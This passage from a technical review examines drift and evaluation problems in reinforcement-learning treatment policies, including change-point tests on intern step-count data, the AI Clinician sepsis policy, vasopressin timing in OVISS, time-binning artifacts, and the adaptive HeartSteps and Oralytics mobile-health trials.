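An invented example shows how this produces such a pattern. Suppose a message adds 300 steps a day in weeks 1 to 12, removes 200 in weeks 13 to 16 and adds 300 again in weeks 17 to 22. For the last 10 weeks, which contain only the second change, the largest weighted difference is 245 steps. For all 22 weeks it is only 100, because every cut leaves weeks when the message helps on both sides. Using all 22 weeks also reduces the noise, but only by about a third, which is less than the drop in the difference, so the evidence for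 a change becomes weaker.

A learner that starts at the latest change then uses only 6 weeks of data, although 18 weeks follow the current dynamics. Suppose the estimated effect from a single week has a standard error of 500 steps. With only those 6 weeks, the learner has a 7% chance of wrongly concluding that messages reduce activity. Pooling all 22 weeks lowers the average effect from 300 to 209 steps, but it lowers the standard error by a larger proportion, so the chance of a wrong conclusion drops to 2.5%. Using only the 18 weeks that follow the current dynamics would reduce it to about 0.5%.

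When the p-values show this pattern and the two latest changes are close together, Li and colleagues suggest borrowing more from the older data. Deciding how much more is difficult. In principle, researchers could train one policy on recent data and another on all the data, then keep whichever does better in held-out recent weeks. But a difference of 1% would be hard to detect in so few weeks.

The pediatrics result also weakens Li and colleagues' advice to use the most sensitive version of the test when learning a policy. They reason that missing a change can produce a bad policy, while a false alarm only wastes data. But wasting data can also produce a bad policy. With 211 interns, the last 5 weeks supply about 1,050 intern-weeks, and only around a quarter of those include an activity message. A false alarm would explain the loss in pediatrics about as well as a return of the earlier dynamics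 would.

### How much the step counts can show

These step counts are estimates, because Li and colleagues did not use the learned policies to send messages to any interns. The differences between using recent data and using all data are also small, at about 2% or less.

Such differences are small relative to the likely noise. In emergency medicine, the 4 test weeks contain 564 intern-weeks, of which about 141 should include activity messages. If weekly averages have a standard deviation of 2,000 steps around the values predicted from the state, the estimated effect of a message would have a standard error of about 190 steps, which is more than the gain from change detection. The table's figures are averages over ten splits of the data without standard errors, so the true uncertainty is unknown.

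The evaluation also relies heavily on extrapolation. With a discount factor of 0.9, two thirds of a policy's value comes from after the first four weeks, and with 0.95 it is more than four fifths. Fitted Q-evaluation estimates the value of those later weeks by assuming that the dynamics of the test weeks continue forever and that nothing changed during the test weeks or just before them. That is a bold assumption for pediatrics, where the dynamics seem to have changed twice in 22 weeks.

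The analysis also doesn't show why the dynamics changed. Li and colleagues worry mainly about fatigue, and cite earlier research on HeartSteps, another activity app. But the state contains no count of past messages, and all interns received messages at about the same rate. Growing fatigue, a new hospital rotation and winter would therefore all look like a change over time. If fatigue is the cause, training on recent data only helps to choose messages for interns who are already fatigued.

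### Grouping people as well as weeks

Analysing each specialty separately assumes that everyone in a specialty responds in the same way and changes at the same time. Hu and colleagues drop this assumption and let the data determine the groups. The problem is circular, because finding a group's change point requires knowing who belongs to it, while sorting people by how they respond now requires knowing how far back "now" reaches. Their algorithm alternates between the two:

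1. Start with a guess at how long the current dynamics have lasted, such as the last few weeks for everyone.
2. Sort people into $K$ groups so that one transition model per group fits their recent data as well as possible. Each person counts equally, however long their recent stretch is.
3. Within each group, test ever longer recent stretches until one shows a change, and use the longest stretch before that.
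4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups and change points stop moving, or ten times at most.

The algorithm runs with several starting guesses and several values of $K$. It keeps the result with the best fit after subtracting a penalty of $K\log N$ for $N$ people, which discourages unnecessary groups. Any offline RL algorithm can then learn one policy per group from that group's recent data.

Hu and colleagues assume that each person's dynamics have been stable for some time up to the present, and that people currently fall into a few groups whose members share the same dynamics. Members of a group may have had different histories. If one member changed later than the rest, the algorithm is designed to find that latest change and discards usable data from the others. Unlike the test of $Q^*$, the main version also needs a model of the dynamics, although step 3 could use a test based on Q-functions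 instead.

Assigning people to groups is harder than detecting changes over time. Change detection can pool data from everyone in a group, but each person's group has to be inferred from that person's own record. In theory, the smallest detectable change shrinks like $1/\sqrt{NT}$ for $N$ people and $T$ time points, while the smallest detectable difference between groups shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{T}$. With 150 people and 26 weeks, ignoring constants, a difference between groups must therefore be roughly 12 times as large as a change over time to be detected. If the records stay short, some people will be assigned to the wrong group no matter how many take part.

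A simulation modelled on the Intern Health Study had three groups of 50 simulated people over 26 weeks. One group had one change, another had two and the third had none. When treatment effects and differences between groups were strong, the algorithm recovered the groups and change points almost perfectly. When they were a quarter as strong, it misjudged how long the current stable period had lasted by nearly 20% on average, or about 3 weeks for a change 15 weeks ago. Its grouping score was only slightly above 0.5, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than random. At moderate strength, the results depended on whether the algorithm found the right number of groups.

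Real messages probably resemble the weak case more than the strong one. The simulation also favored the method in some ways. The true dynamics followed a linear model with normal noise, the same type that Hu and colleagues describe fitting in their other simulations. The algorithm could choose only between two, three and four groups, so it could not make the mistake of putting everyone in one group.

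Even a correct grouping can be useless, but grouping helped in a simulation by Hu and colleagues where the best action under one set of dynamics was the worst under the other. Each person's state is a single number $S$, and higher values mostly earn more reward. The next state is $0.5\,SA$ plus noise under one set of dynamics and $-0.5\,SA$ plus noise under the other, where $A$ is the action. The algorithm earned nearly as much reward as a learner that knew the true groups and change points, while methods that ignored the groups, the changes or both did clearly worse.

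Hu and colleagues then replaced the two factors with 0.1 and 0.9. The dynamics still differ a great deal, and the algorithm found much of the structure. When changes were abrupt, its average error in the length of the current stretch was 6%. But both factors are positive, so the best action always matches the sign of $S$. Pooling the data from all people and times gave the best policy, because every data point was informative about the same decision. The loss from splitting the data was small. Li and colleagues' test could also split the data unnecessarily, since the values in $Q^*$ differ between the two sets of dynamics even though the best action in each state is the same.

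## Treatment policies learned from intensive care records

The Intern Health Study assigned its messages at random, but doctors in intensive care choose the treatments, often for reasons they don't record. If patients seem to respond differently in later years, the disease may have changed, doctors may have changed whom they treat, or researchers may have distorted the data while preparing them. Researchers still learn policies from these records because they cover tens of thousands of patients and include deaths, which a study of phone messages cannot do.

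### The AI Clinician

The best-known policy of this kind is the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluid and vasopressors for sepsis. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues introduced it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They trained it on 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III, a database of Boston intensive care records from 2001 to 2012, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 intensive care units elsewhere in the United States.

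Komorowski and colleagues sorted the measurements from up to 72 hours of each patient's care into 750 clusters, which served as states. As in the first section's sepsis example, they used four-hour steps and 25 dose combinations. The reward was 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient had died. To estimate the dynamics, they counted how often each treatment led from one state to another. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so the policy could choose only among treatments that doctors had used fairly often. The counts pool all the years, so a transition from 2002 has the same influence as one from 2011.

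Komorowski and colleagues built 500 such models from different random samples of the Boston data and kept the one with the best lower confidence limit under weighted importance sampling. In the outside units, its policy had an estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. Ignoring discounting, these values correspond to mortality of about 8% and 22%. A difference that large would be extraordinary, since, as Komorowski and colleagues note, attempts to develop new treatments that lower sepsis mortality had all failed over the previous 10 to 15 years.

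They also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors gave roughly the doses that the AI Clinician recommended. For vasopressors, doctors' doses matched the policy's recommendations 58% of the time. But patients received vasopressors only 17% of the time, so at least 41 of those 58 percentage points must be cases where the doctor gave no vasopressor and the policy recommended none. Patients who need no drug to support their blood pressure tend to survive regardless of what a policy recommends.

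### A policy that treats nobody

In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) evaluated a policy that never gives fluid or vasopressors. In most of their runs, it had a higher estimated value than the doctors' own practice. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that evaluating this policy with importance sampling discards every patient who received either treatment, leaving only the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician's score cannot have the same flaw, because the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than doctors give.

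This reply explains the odd result but doesn't show that the estimate is reliable. A policy can also score well by agreeing with doctors mainly about patients who would have survived anyway, even while recommending plenty of drugs for everyone else. To avoid weights of exactly zero, the evaluation assumed that the AI Clinician would give the recommended treatment 99% of the time and one of the other 24 treatments 1% of the time. If that 1% is spread evenly, the policy's probability for a treatment it doesn't recommend is about 2,400 times smaller than for one it does. An average stay has about 14 steps, so the estimate depends mainly on patients whose doctors agreed with the policy at almost every step. In 237 of the 750 states, doctors chose the recommended treatment at most 5% of the time.

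Some of the criticism was weaker. Jeter and colleagues trained their own model on 5,366 patients who had all received both fluid and vasopressors. Komorowski and colleagues point out that a different model trained on a different group of patients cannot show whether the original results are reproducible. They also stress that the system is "nowhere near ready" to direct dosing.

Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million stays under the doctors' policy to show that their estimated dynamics were accurate. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data, and the average stay lasted 14.51 steps, compared with 14.42. This is a good check on the model's arithmetic, but it doesn't test whether the dynamics stayed the same over time. A model fitted to twelve years of pooled data should reproduce the average mortality of those years even if mortality halved between the first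 year and the last.

### Other hospitals, same years

The outside records in the AI Clinician study run from 2003 to 2016 and overlap with the Boston data for ten years. The study therefore tested whether the policy works in other places, but not whether it keeps working over time. Komorowski and colleagues also removed some of the drift that a system in use would face. Because hospitals' record-keeping could change over time, they dropped any hospital's data for years with fewer than six drug records per patient per day. In all, they excluded 331 of 459 intensive care units for incomplete data.

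Later sepsis studies have also mostly tested policies in a different place, or under the same conditions as in training. *A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise in optimal treatment* reports results for 1,500 patients from the same multi-hospital database, selected because they had fewer missing values. The estimated survival rate was 95.8% for the policy that used human expertise and between 93.4% and 94.6% for the four simpler algorithms. Another team trained a sepsis policy on the American MIMIC records and transferred it to patients in Amsterdam, so the country, the patients and local practice all changed at once. *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy* randomly split patients within one Amsterdam database, so the training and test patients came from the same hospital and the same years.

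A policy may also have to work in a different department of the same hospital. In *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care* (2025), Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues examined the AI Clinician in emergency departments, where many of the crucial decisions about sepsis are made. The AI Clinician learned patient dynamics from people who had already reached intensive care.

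### OVISS and the timing of vasopressin

The largest recent test of a learned policy for septic shock concerns the narrower decision of when to start vasopressin. Doctors usually start with norepinephrine and may add vasopressin as a second drug, but nobody knows when it is best to do so. In the OVISS study, reported in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for deciding every hour whether to start vasopressin. Its reward combined survival with changes in blood pressure, organ function, blood lactate and norepinephrine dose.

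The training data came from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals between 2012 and 2023. The internal test used another 628 patients, drawn at random from the same hospitals and years. In three outside datasets, covering 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals, the policy would have given vasopressin to 87% of patients, compared with the 31% who received it. It would also have started vasopressin at a lower norepinephrine dose, a median of 0.20 rather than 0.37 micrograms per kilogram per minute.

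The policy's estimated reward was 31 points higher than the doctors' in the outside data (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). In the internal test the difference was 15 points (−48 to 129), and the California sample was too small to show whether the policy was better. Kalimouttou and colleagues also compared patients hour by hour according to whether their doctors had acted as the policy would. Agreement with the policy was associated with lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 0.73 to 0.91).

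The policy's advantage therefore held in hospitals that used vasopressin quite differently. Doctors gave it to almost half of the Boston patients but only a quarter of those in Pittsburgh, where they started it at about twice the norepinephrine dose. The result was much less robust to choices in the analysis. With two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, or with equal weights for the parts of the reward, the association with mortality was no longer statistically significant. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 changed the odds ratio to 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11).

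The benefit is also larger than randomized trials would suggest. Trials of vasopressin and similar drugs give a relative risk of death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04), according to *ABC’S of AI*, a guide for clinicians that appraises the study. If OVISS's odds ratio applied to the whole hospital stay, it would correspond to a relative risk of about 0.88 at the outside patients' 41% mortality, just inside the trials' interval. The trials did not test this policy's timing, so a well-timed start could in principle do better than vasopressin does on average. But the policy relied most heavily on the time since shock began, whereas *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, a commentary from the Society of Critical Care Medicine, attributes outcomes to the severity of shock rather than to time cut-offs.

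OVISS provides almost no evidence about drift between years, because its external patients were treated from 2008 to 2020 and the training data already covered most of that period. A hospital that adopted the policy now would apply it to patients treated later than any in the study.

None of the policies described here was tested on data from the same hospital as its training data but from different years. Such tests are routine for prediction models but seem to be rare for treatment policies. Prospective tests, which involve new patients, are also rare. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 studies of offline RL in healthcare. Three tested a policy in a human trial and two in a simulator, while the other 45 relied entirely on past records.

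### When doctors change and the drug does not

Testing a policy on records from later years would show whether its estimated value changes, but the estimate can change even if patients respond to treatment as before. Suppose half of patients are severely ill and half are mildly ill, and that without treatment 40% of the severe group and 10% of the mild group die. A drug lowers the risk of death by 5 percentage points in both groups. Doctors can see who is severely ill, but the records don't show it.

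At first, doctors give the drug only to severely ill patients. The drug looks harmful because 35% of treated patients die, compared with 10% of untreated patients. Later, doctors give it at random, and 20% of treated patients die, compared with 25% of untreated patients. This difference reflects the drug's true benefit. The table also includes some stages between these two and one after them.

| Severe patients treated | Mild patients treated | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it | Apparent effect (points) |
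|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 35% | 10% | +25 |
| 80% | 20% | 29% | 16% | +13 |
| 60% | 40% | 23% | 22% | +1 |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 25% | −5 |
| 40% | 60% | 17% | 28% | −11 |

If a hospital moved down the table over ten years, the drug would appear in its records to change gradually from harmful to very good, even though the drug's effect was 5 points throughout. A test for change points could detect a change, and a learner that discarded the old data would switch from withholding the drug to giving it.

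As in the earlier example of drugs A and B, monitoring mortality or a predictor's calibration would miss the change, because overall mortality is 22.5% in every row. Pharmacy figures would miss it too, because half of all patients receive the drug in every row. Detecting the change requires a record of severity. In the middle rows, comparing treated and untreated patients of the same severity gives the correct difference of 5 points. That comparison is impossible in the first row, because every severely ill patient received the drug and no mildly ill patient did.

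The variables missing from OVISS included the source of the infection and the time until doctors brought it under control. A team that drains an abscess quickly may also start vasopressin early, and Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that early use may partly reflect closer attention to the patient. They calculated that a hidden factor could explain the whole result if it were associated with both agreement and mortality by a factor of about 1.46. That is much weaker than the effect of severity in the example above, which quadruples mortality. When they added hospital and unit characteristics to the analysis of the Pittsburgh patients, the odds ratio was 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01).

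The study also checked an outcome that vasopressin should not affect: whether a patient died in an odd- or even-numbered time block. Vasopressin showed no association with this outcome. But hidden severity would raise deaths in odd and even blocks alike, so the check could pass even if severity had badly biased the main result.

Confounding alone can make a learned policy look like an improvement, as the title of Rhee's stroke study, *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, suggests. When practice changes, the size of this bias also differs from year to year. For example, vasopressin use has increased over time, so records from 2012 and 2023 probably differ in which patients received it, even if its effect on the body has stayed the same.

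### Bins that reverse cause and effect

Data preparation can also make fixed dynamics look different. Nurses and doctors act at irregular times, but a standard MDP has evenly spaced steps, so researchers usually group the records into bins of one or more hours. Of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 used data binned into regular time intervals.

Within a bin, it is no longer clear whether a measurement came before or after a treatment. The recommended remedy is to pair the treatment in each bin with the measurements from the previous bin, but this can reverse cause and effect. Suppose a patient's glucose is high at 9:05 and a nurse raises the insulin rate at 9:19. With one-hour bins, the increase in insulin is paired with the normal glucose readings from 8:00 to 9:00. The high reading that prompted the increase falls in the next observation, so it looks like a result of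 the insulin.

Frost and colleagues measured how often this happens in the records of 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin infusions. More than 70% of such pairs were reversed, and wider bins reversed more of them. This is about what one would expect from the median delay between a high reading and an insulin increase, which was 14 minutes. Two events that far apart have a 77% chance of falling in the same one-hour bin and a 94% chance of falling in the same four-hour bin.

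Such reversals can look like drift. If a busier ward took 45 minutes to respond instead of 14, only 25% of these pairs would share a one-hour bin. The binned records would then show a different relationship between insulin and glucose, even though patients responded to insulin as before. Faster laboratory results or a new nursing schedule could have a similar effect.

To find out how much binning harms a policy, Frost and colleagues ran a trial with 30 simulated diabetes patients. Eighteen supplied training data, six helped to choose settings and six served as the test group. A reasonably good policy adjusted insulin at random intervals of 10 minutes to 2 hours. The researchers trained three algorithms on the original records, on versions in two-hour and four-hour bins, and on a version that treated every 10 minutes as a separate decision. With the original records, the learning target was

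$$y=r+\gamma^{\Delta t}\,V(s'),$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time until the next decision, $r$ the discounted reward collected in the meantime and $V(s')$ the estimated value of the next state. A long wait therefore counts as a long wait, whereas a standard MDP treats every step as equally long.

The two algorithms that try to improve on the recorded policy clearly did so when trained on the original records. When trained on four-hour bins, all three algorithms did worse than the recorded policy, and performance was up to 60% lower than with the original records. Fitted Q-evaluation did not reveal the problem because it was fitted to the same distorted records as the policies and so had the same errors. From binned data, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the policies achieved, but its predictions from the original records were fairly accurate.

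The loss may be larger or smaller in sepsis. In this simulator, decisions came at random times, and a four-hour bin merged nearly four of them on average. Real doctors act sooner when a patient deteriorates, so the timing of their decisions contains information that binning also removes.

### Time steps in sepsis

In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III. They scaled fluid doses to the step length and tested every policy on data at all four step lengths. When they tested a policy trained on four-hour steps on hourly data, for example, they held each recommendation for four steps.

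No step length was best throughout, and the results depended on how the algorithm estimated the doctors' behaviour. One version used a fixed estimate based on similar patients, and the other trained a neural network alongside the policy. With the fixed estimate, one-hour and two-hour steps gave the best and most stable results overall. With the neural network, the scores varied more and fell below the doctors' in 12 of 32 comparisons, compared with 7 of 32 for the fixed estimate.

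Policies with short time steps are harder to evaluate because they have more chances to disagree with the doctors. In a test group of about 2,750 patients, the effective sample size under importance sampling for policies with the fixed estimate was between 26 and 50 patients on hourly data, but above 300 on eight-hour data. The differences between policies were also small compared with the uncertainty. The doctors' practice had a value of 94.09 on a scale where 100 means that everyone survives, and only three of the 32 selected policies had a 95% importance sampling interval entirely above that value.

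These results are weaker evidence against four-hour steps than the simulated trial is, because nobody knows the true value of any of the sepsis policies. They do show that researchers need to account for the time step when comparing policies from different studies. If a study of records from the 2000s used four-hour steps and a study of records from the 2010s used hourly ones, different recommendations would not be evidence that sepsis or its treatment had changed.

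### Recommendations that depend on the analyst

The evaluation method, the reward and the version of the MDP matter as much as the time step. *Position* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis records that varied all three. An algorithm's apparent performance varied considerably with these choices, and in some cases a random policy scored better than the RL algorithms. Many earlier studies did not include such simple comparisons, so their readers could not tell whether a random policy would have done better.

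Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, varied the reward more systematically. They learned ventilator settings from 1,118 Dutch intensive care admissions during the first two waves of COVID-19. Their reward combined short-term measures of gas exchange with longer-term outcomes such as death and length of stay, and nobody knows how much weight each part should have. They therefore trained policies with six weightings, from 0.25 to 8, and evaluated each policy under all six.

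They trained 69,120 models and derived two policies from each, one of which could change a ventilator setting by only one level at a time. Of the resulting 138,240 policies, 17,182 looked good at first, but 44% of those no longer did when they changed the weights in the evaluation. About 9,600 policies still looked good, but a study that used only one weighting could not have distinguished them from the ones that stopped looking good.

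The AI Clinician had a similar weakness. Komorowski and colleagues kept its policy fixed and estimated the doctors' behaviour from 500 different clusterings of the training data. The policy's lower confidence limit exceeded the doctors' upper limit in 66.4% of the clusterings. In the other third, the claim of a statistically safe improvement would have failed because of an arbitrary step in the analysis.

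Most of these experiments examine whether a policy's score is stable. Less work has examined whether the policy itself is stable, although the sepsis policies of Gottesman and colleagues and of Lu and colleagues changed with the random seed. According to Sun and Tang, Lu and colleagues' policies also changed substantially when the time step was shortened from four hours to one. None of these experiments varied the years of the training data, so they don't show whether policies trained on data from different years disagree more than policies trained on data from the same years.

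### Training on earlier years and testing on later ones

A better design would isolate the effect of time. If a hospital had reliably dated records from 2012 to 2023, researchers could train one set of policies on 2012–2015 and another on 2016–2019, with equally many patients, and test both on 2020–2023. Better nursing or sicker patients in the test years would affect both sets, so a difference between them would be more informative than a fall in one old policy's score. Training several policies per period would also show how much policies disagree when they are trained on the same period.

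Researchers running the study should report how many returning patients appear in both the training and test years, or remove them. They should also report the effective sample size and how often doctors in the test years chose the treatment each policy recommends. If a new guideline has made the treatment an old policy most often recommends rare, that policy's score will depend on a few unusual patients. Even with good overlap, small changes would be hard to detect. In Sun and Tang's hourly data, the 95% interval for a typical policy was more than four points wide, while mortality was only 5.9%.

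A study should keep variable definitions and time steps the same in all periods and report whether the delay between measurements and treatments has changed. Otherwise, new record software or slower care on the ward could produce the difference between periods.

This design can show whether older data lead to worse decisions if the test itself is sound. In the hidden-severity example, policies trained while doctors treated only severely ill patients would withhold the drug, and policies trained on random treatment would give it. If doctors still treated at random in the test years, the newer policies would correctly score 5 points better, even though the drug had not changed. But if doctors in the test years treated 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones, estimated mortality would be 16% for withholding the drug and 29% for giving it, so the test would favour the older, worse policies.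 Records can therefore document changes in practice, measurement and outcomes, but researchers can attribute a change to patients' responses only if the records contain the reasons for treatment or if something other than those reasons decided who received it.

A trial now provides that kind of variation for vasopressin. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes VASSPR, in which 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho switch repeatedly between two strategies in a randomized order. Under one, doctors are to add vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute. Under the other, they wait until it reaches 0.4. The median doses in OVISS, 0.20 for the policy and 0.37 for doctors, lie between these thresholds, so the trial tests starting earlier in general but not the learned policy.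 Because each hospital uses both strategies, researchers could also compare the benefit of an early start in the first and last periods of the trial. Doctors may depart from the assigned strategy, which would make any difference harder to detect. However, a hidden change in which patients they consider severe would no longer look like a change in the drug's effect.

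## Algorithms that keep learning during health trials

The vasopressin trial switches hospitals between two strategies that researchers wrote down in advance. Some mobile health trials instead let an algorithm revise its policy while people use it. The algorithm records the probability of every action, so researchers don't have to guess why it chose a treatment. The risk is also low, since an unwanted phone prompt is only a nuisance. But as Zhao notes, mobile health studies often measure an immediate behaviour instead of a lasting effect on health.

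### Thompson sampling for a prompt

Two of the best-documented examples are HeartSteps, which encourages physical activity, and Oralytics, which encourages toothbrushing. Both use *Thompson sampling*, which takes each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far. Suppose that the benefit of a prompt in state $s$ is $f(s)^\top\beta$, where $f(s)$ is a short list of features such as location and recent activity. The algorithm starts with a normal distribution for the unknown coefficients $\beta$ and updates it with each batch of data. If the current distribution has mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the probability of sending a prompt is

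$$\Pr(A=1\mid s)=\Pr\big(f(s)^\top\beta>0\big)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{f(s)^\top\mu}{\sqrt{f(s)^\top\Sigma f(s)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. If the estimated benefit is 50 steps with a standard deviation of 50, the algorithm sends a prompt 84% of the time. Once more data have halved the standard deviation, it does so 98% of the time. Experimentation therefore fades as evidence accumulates, which is risky under drift.

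In its basic form, the method considers only the immediate reward, so it would keep sending messages that help today even if they made the user ignore next week's prompts.

### HeartSteps and treatment burden

The first HeartSteps trial suggests that a treatment's effect can shrink during a study. In this six-week micro-randomized trial, 44 adults could receive up to five activity suggestions a day. *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* reports that a suggestion increased steps in the next 30 minutes by 14% on average (p = 0.06), but by 66%, or 167 steps, at the start of the study. A later analysis, *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025), found a similar pattern over a longer period. A suggestion at the start of the study may have added 344 steps a day in week 6, but later suggestions probably had a smaller effect.

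The first trial sent suggestions with a constant probability, so a change in policy cannot explain the decline. Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized HeartSteps*, designed a learning algorithm for the second trial, a 90-day study of people with slightly raised blood pressure. They had found that suggestions seemed to work less well after a period with many of them. The algorithm therefore tracks a "dosage" $X_t$, which stands for treatment burden:

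$$X_{t+1}=0.95\,X_t+\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the app sent any suggestion since the last decision,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With five decisions a day, a suggestion loses half its weight in a little under three days. The dosage approaches 20 for someone who receives a suggestion at every decision and is about 8 for someone who receives one at 40% of decisions.

The algorithm then estimates what a suggestion costs later. Let $H(x,a)$ be the expected discounted reward from all future decisions after action $a$ at dosage $x$. The delayed cost of a suggestion is

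$$\eta(x)=\gamma\,\big[H(x,0)-H(x,1)\big],$$

and the algorithm replaces the zero in Thompson sampling with this cost, so it sends a suggestion with probability $\Pr(f(s)^\top\beta>\eta(x))$. In the example above, a delayed cost of 75 steps would lower the probability from 84% to 31%. To calculate $H$, the algorithm uses a deliberately simple MDP in which a suggestion affects the future only by raising the dosage. A full model of how location, weather and activity develop would need far more data than one person provides.

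The algorithm keeps the probability of a suggestion between 0.1 and 0.8, so it never settles completely on one action. (A later analysis of the trial gives the range as 0.2 to 0.8.) Every night, the algorithm updates $\mu$, $\Sigma$ and $\eta$ separately for each participant.

Liao and colleagues tested the design on simulated participants based on the first trial. It earned more total reward than ordinary Thompson sampling for 29 of 37 participants. But in these simulations, the effect of a suggestion depended on the same features that the algorithm used, with coefficients that never changed. The treatment effect therefore drifted only in ways that the algorithm already tracked.

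### Changes that nightly updates miss

HeartSteps handles one kind of drift very well. People's activity changes with the weather, their work and their health, whether or not they receive suggestions. To keep such changes from distorting the estimated benefit, the algorithm fits a model that is, in simplified form,

$$R_t=\text{baseline}_t+(A_t-\pi_t)\,f(s_t)^\top\beta+\text{noise},$$

where $\pi_t$ is the probability with which it sent the suggestion. Suppose a participant walks less in winter and also happens to receive more suggestions then. A plain comparison could blame the suggestions for the lower step count. Subtracting $\pi_t$ prevents this, because whether the app sends a suggestion at a given moment is random once $\pi_t$ is set. The estimate of $\beta$ stays unbiased even if the model of the baseline is wrong, provided the model of the treatment effect is right.

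Changes in the treatment effect itself are harder to handle. The nightly update gives the first day's data the same weight as the most recent day's, so unless dosage explains a decline in the effect, the estimate adapts as slowly as the pooled estimate in the first section's prompt example.

Under the trial protocol, *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, the probability of a suggestion should fall if a participant stops responding, "to give the individual a break". Among the first eight pilot participants, one person's estimated response began to decline around 10 July, but the probability of a suggestion did not really start to fall until 16 July, a delay of up to 30 decisions. For another participant, the estimated benefit fell below zero, yet the app still sent suggestions with a probability of 0.2 to 0.4. Liao and colleagues considered these probabilities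 too high and began to revise the algorithm.

On average, the pilot participants took 125 more steps in the half hour after each decision time than in their first week, before suggestions began. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because the pilot had no comparison group and the app had other features that encouraged activity.

The HeartSteps trials also differed from one another. *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares the second and third trials with the fourth. The second enrolled 59 heart patients in Seattle for six months, and the third enrolled 60 there for nine months. (Earlier papers give a different enrolment and duration for the second trial.) The fourth enrolled 79 overweight adults in Southern California for a year. In Seattle, people walked most between noon and 3 p.m. In California, activity peaked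 in the early morning and again in the late afternoon, possibly because the pandemic had made hybrid work common. The place, population and period changed together, so the data can't show which of them mattered.

Differences between trial populations are a problem for an algorithm that starts with what it learned in the previous trial. Xu and colleagues propose testing algorithms on simulated participants adjusted to the next trial's population. Their simulator, trained on earlier HeartSteps data and data from about 1,500 people who wore activity trackers, reproduced the activity patterns in the fourth HeartSteps trial better than simpler simulators. They have not yet shown that using the simulator leads to better algorithms.

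### Apparent personalization

When researchers review a participant's data after a trial, they may see that the estimated benefit of a prompt stayed above zero for weeks. This can happen by chance, even if the algorithm has not learned what works for that person. Each night's estimate uses almost the same data as the previous night's, so a few lucky responses early on can keep the estimate positive for a long time. The algorithm also chooses its actions at random, and different random choices could have produced a different trend.

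Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Did we personalize?*, developed a test for this and applied it to HeartSteps data from 91 users over 90 days. They first calculated how often each user's estimated benefit, after subtracting the delayed cost, was positive. A user counted as apparently personalized if this share was at least 90% or at most 10%. The test then works as follows:

1. Fit a model of the user's step counts and set the effect of a suggestion to zero in every state.
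2. Rerun the study for that user 500 times. Keep the recorded circumstances and the model's errors, but let the algorithm choose new actions and update itself each night.
3. Calculate the same share in every rerun.
4. Check how often the reruns, in which there is nothing to learn, look as personalized as the real data.

The algorithm appeared to personalize suggestions for 18 of the 63 users with enough data. That count could easily be chance, since about 20% of the simulated trials produced one at least as extreme. But 17 of the 18 users had a consistently positive estimate, more than in any of the 500 simulated trials, and only one had a consistently negative estimate, fewer than in any simulated trial. Individually, 13 of the 18 had results that the simulated reruns almost never matched. So the algorithm probably learned that suggestions helped a good number of users.

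Ghosh and colleagues used the same approach to find out which features mattered. For 39 of 60 users, far more than chance would produce, the algorithm's estimate of the benefit consistently differed depending on how variable their recent activity had been. The estimate consistently differed with app engagement for 4 of 43 users, fewer than in the simulated trials, although the designers had expected engagement to be useful.

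However, this test cannot show that the algorithm adapts to drift, and it can count against an algorithm that does. Suppose suggestions help a user for the first half of the study and annoy them in the second half. An algorithm that tracked this perfectly would estimate a positive effect half the time, so the test would classify the user as not personalized. A test for adaptation would have to simulate users whose response changes and check whether the algorithm's estimates follow the change.

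### Oralytics

Oralytics combines an electric toothbrush that records brushing with an app that sends prompts. Its first trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and enrolled 79 patients from Los Angeles dental clinics for 70 days each. In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) analysed 72 of them because a software fault had spoiled the data of the other seven. Twice a day, the algorithm decided whether to send a prompt before the participant's usual brushing time. Its reward was based on brushing quality, measured in seconds, and adjusted for the later effects of prompts.

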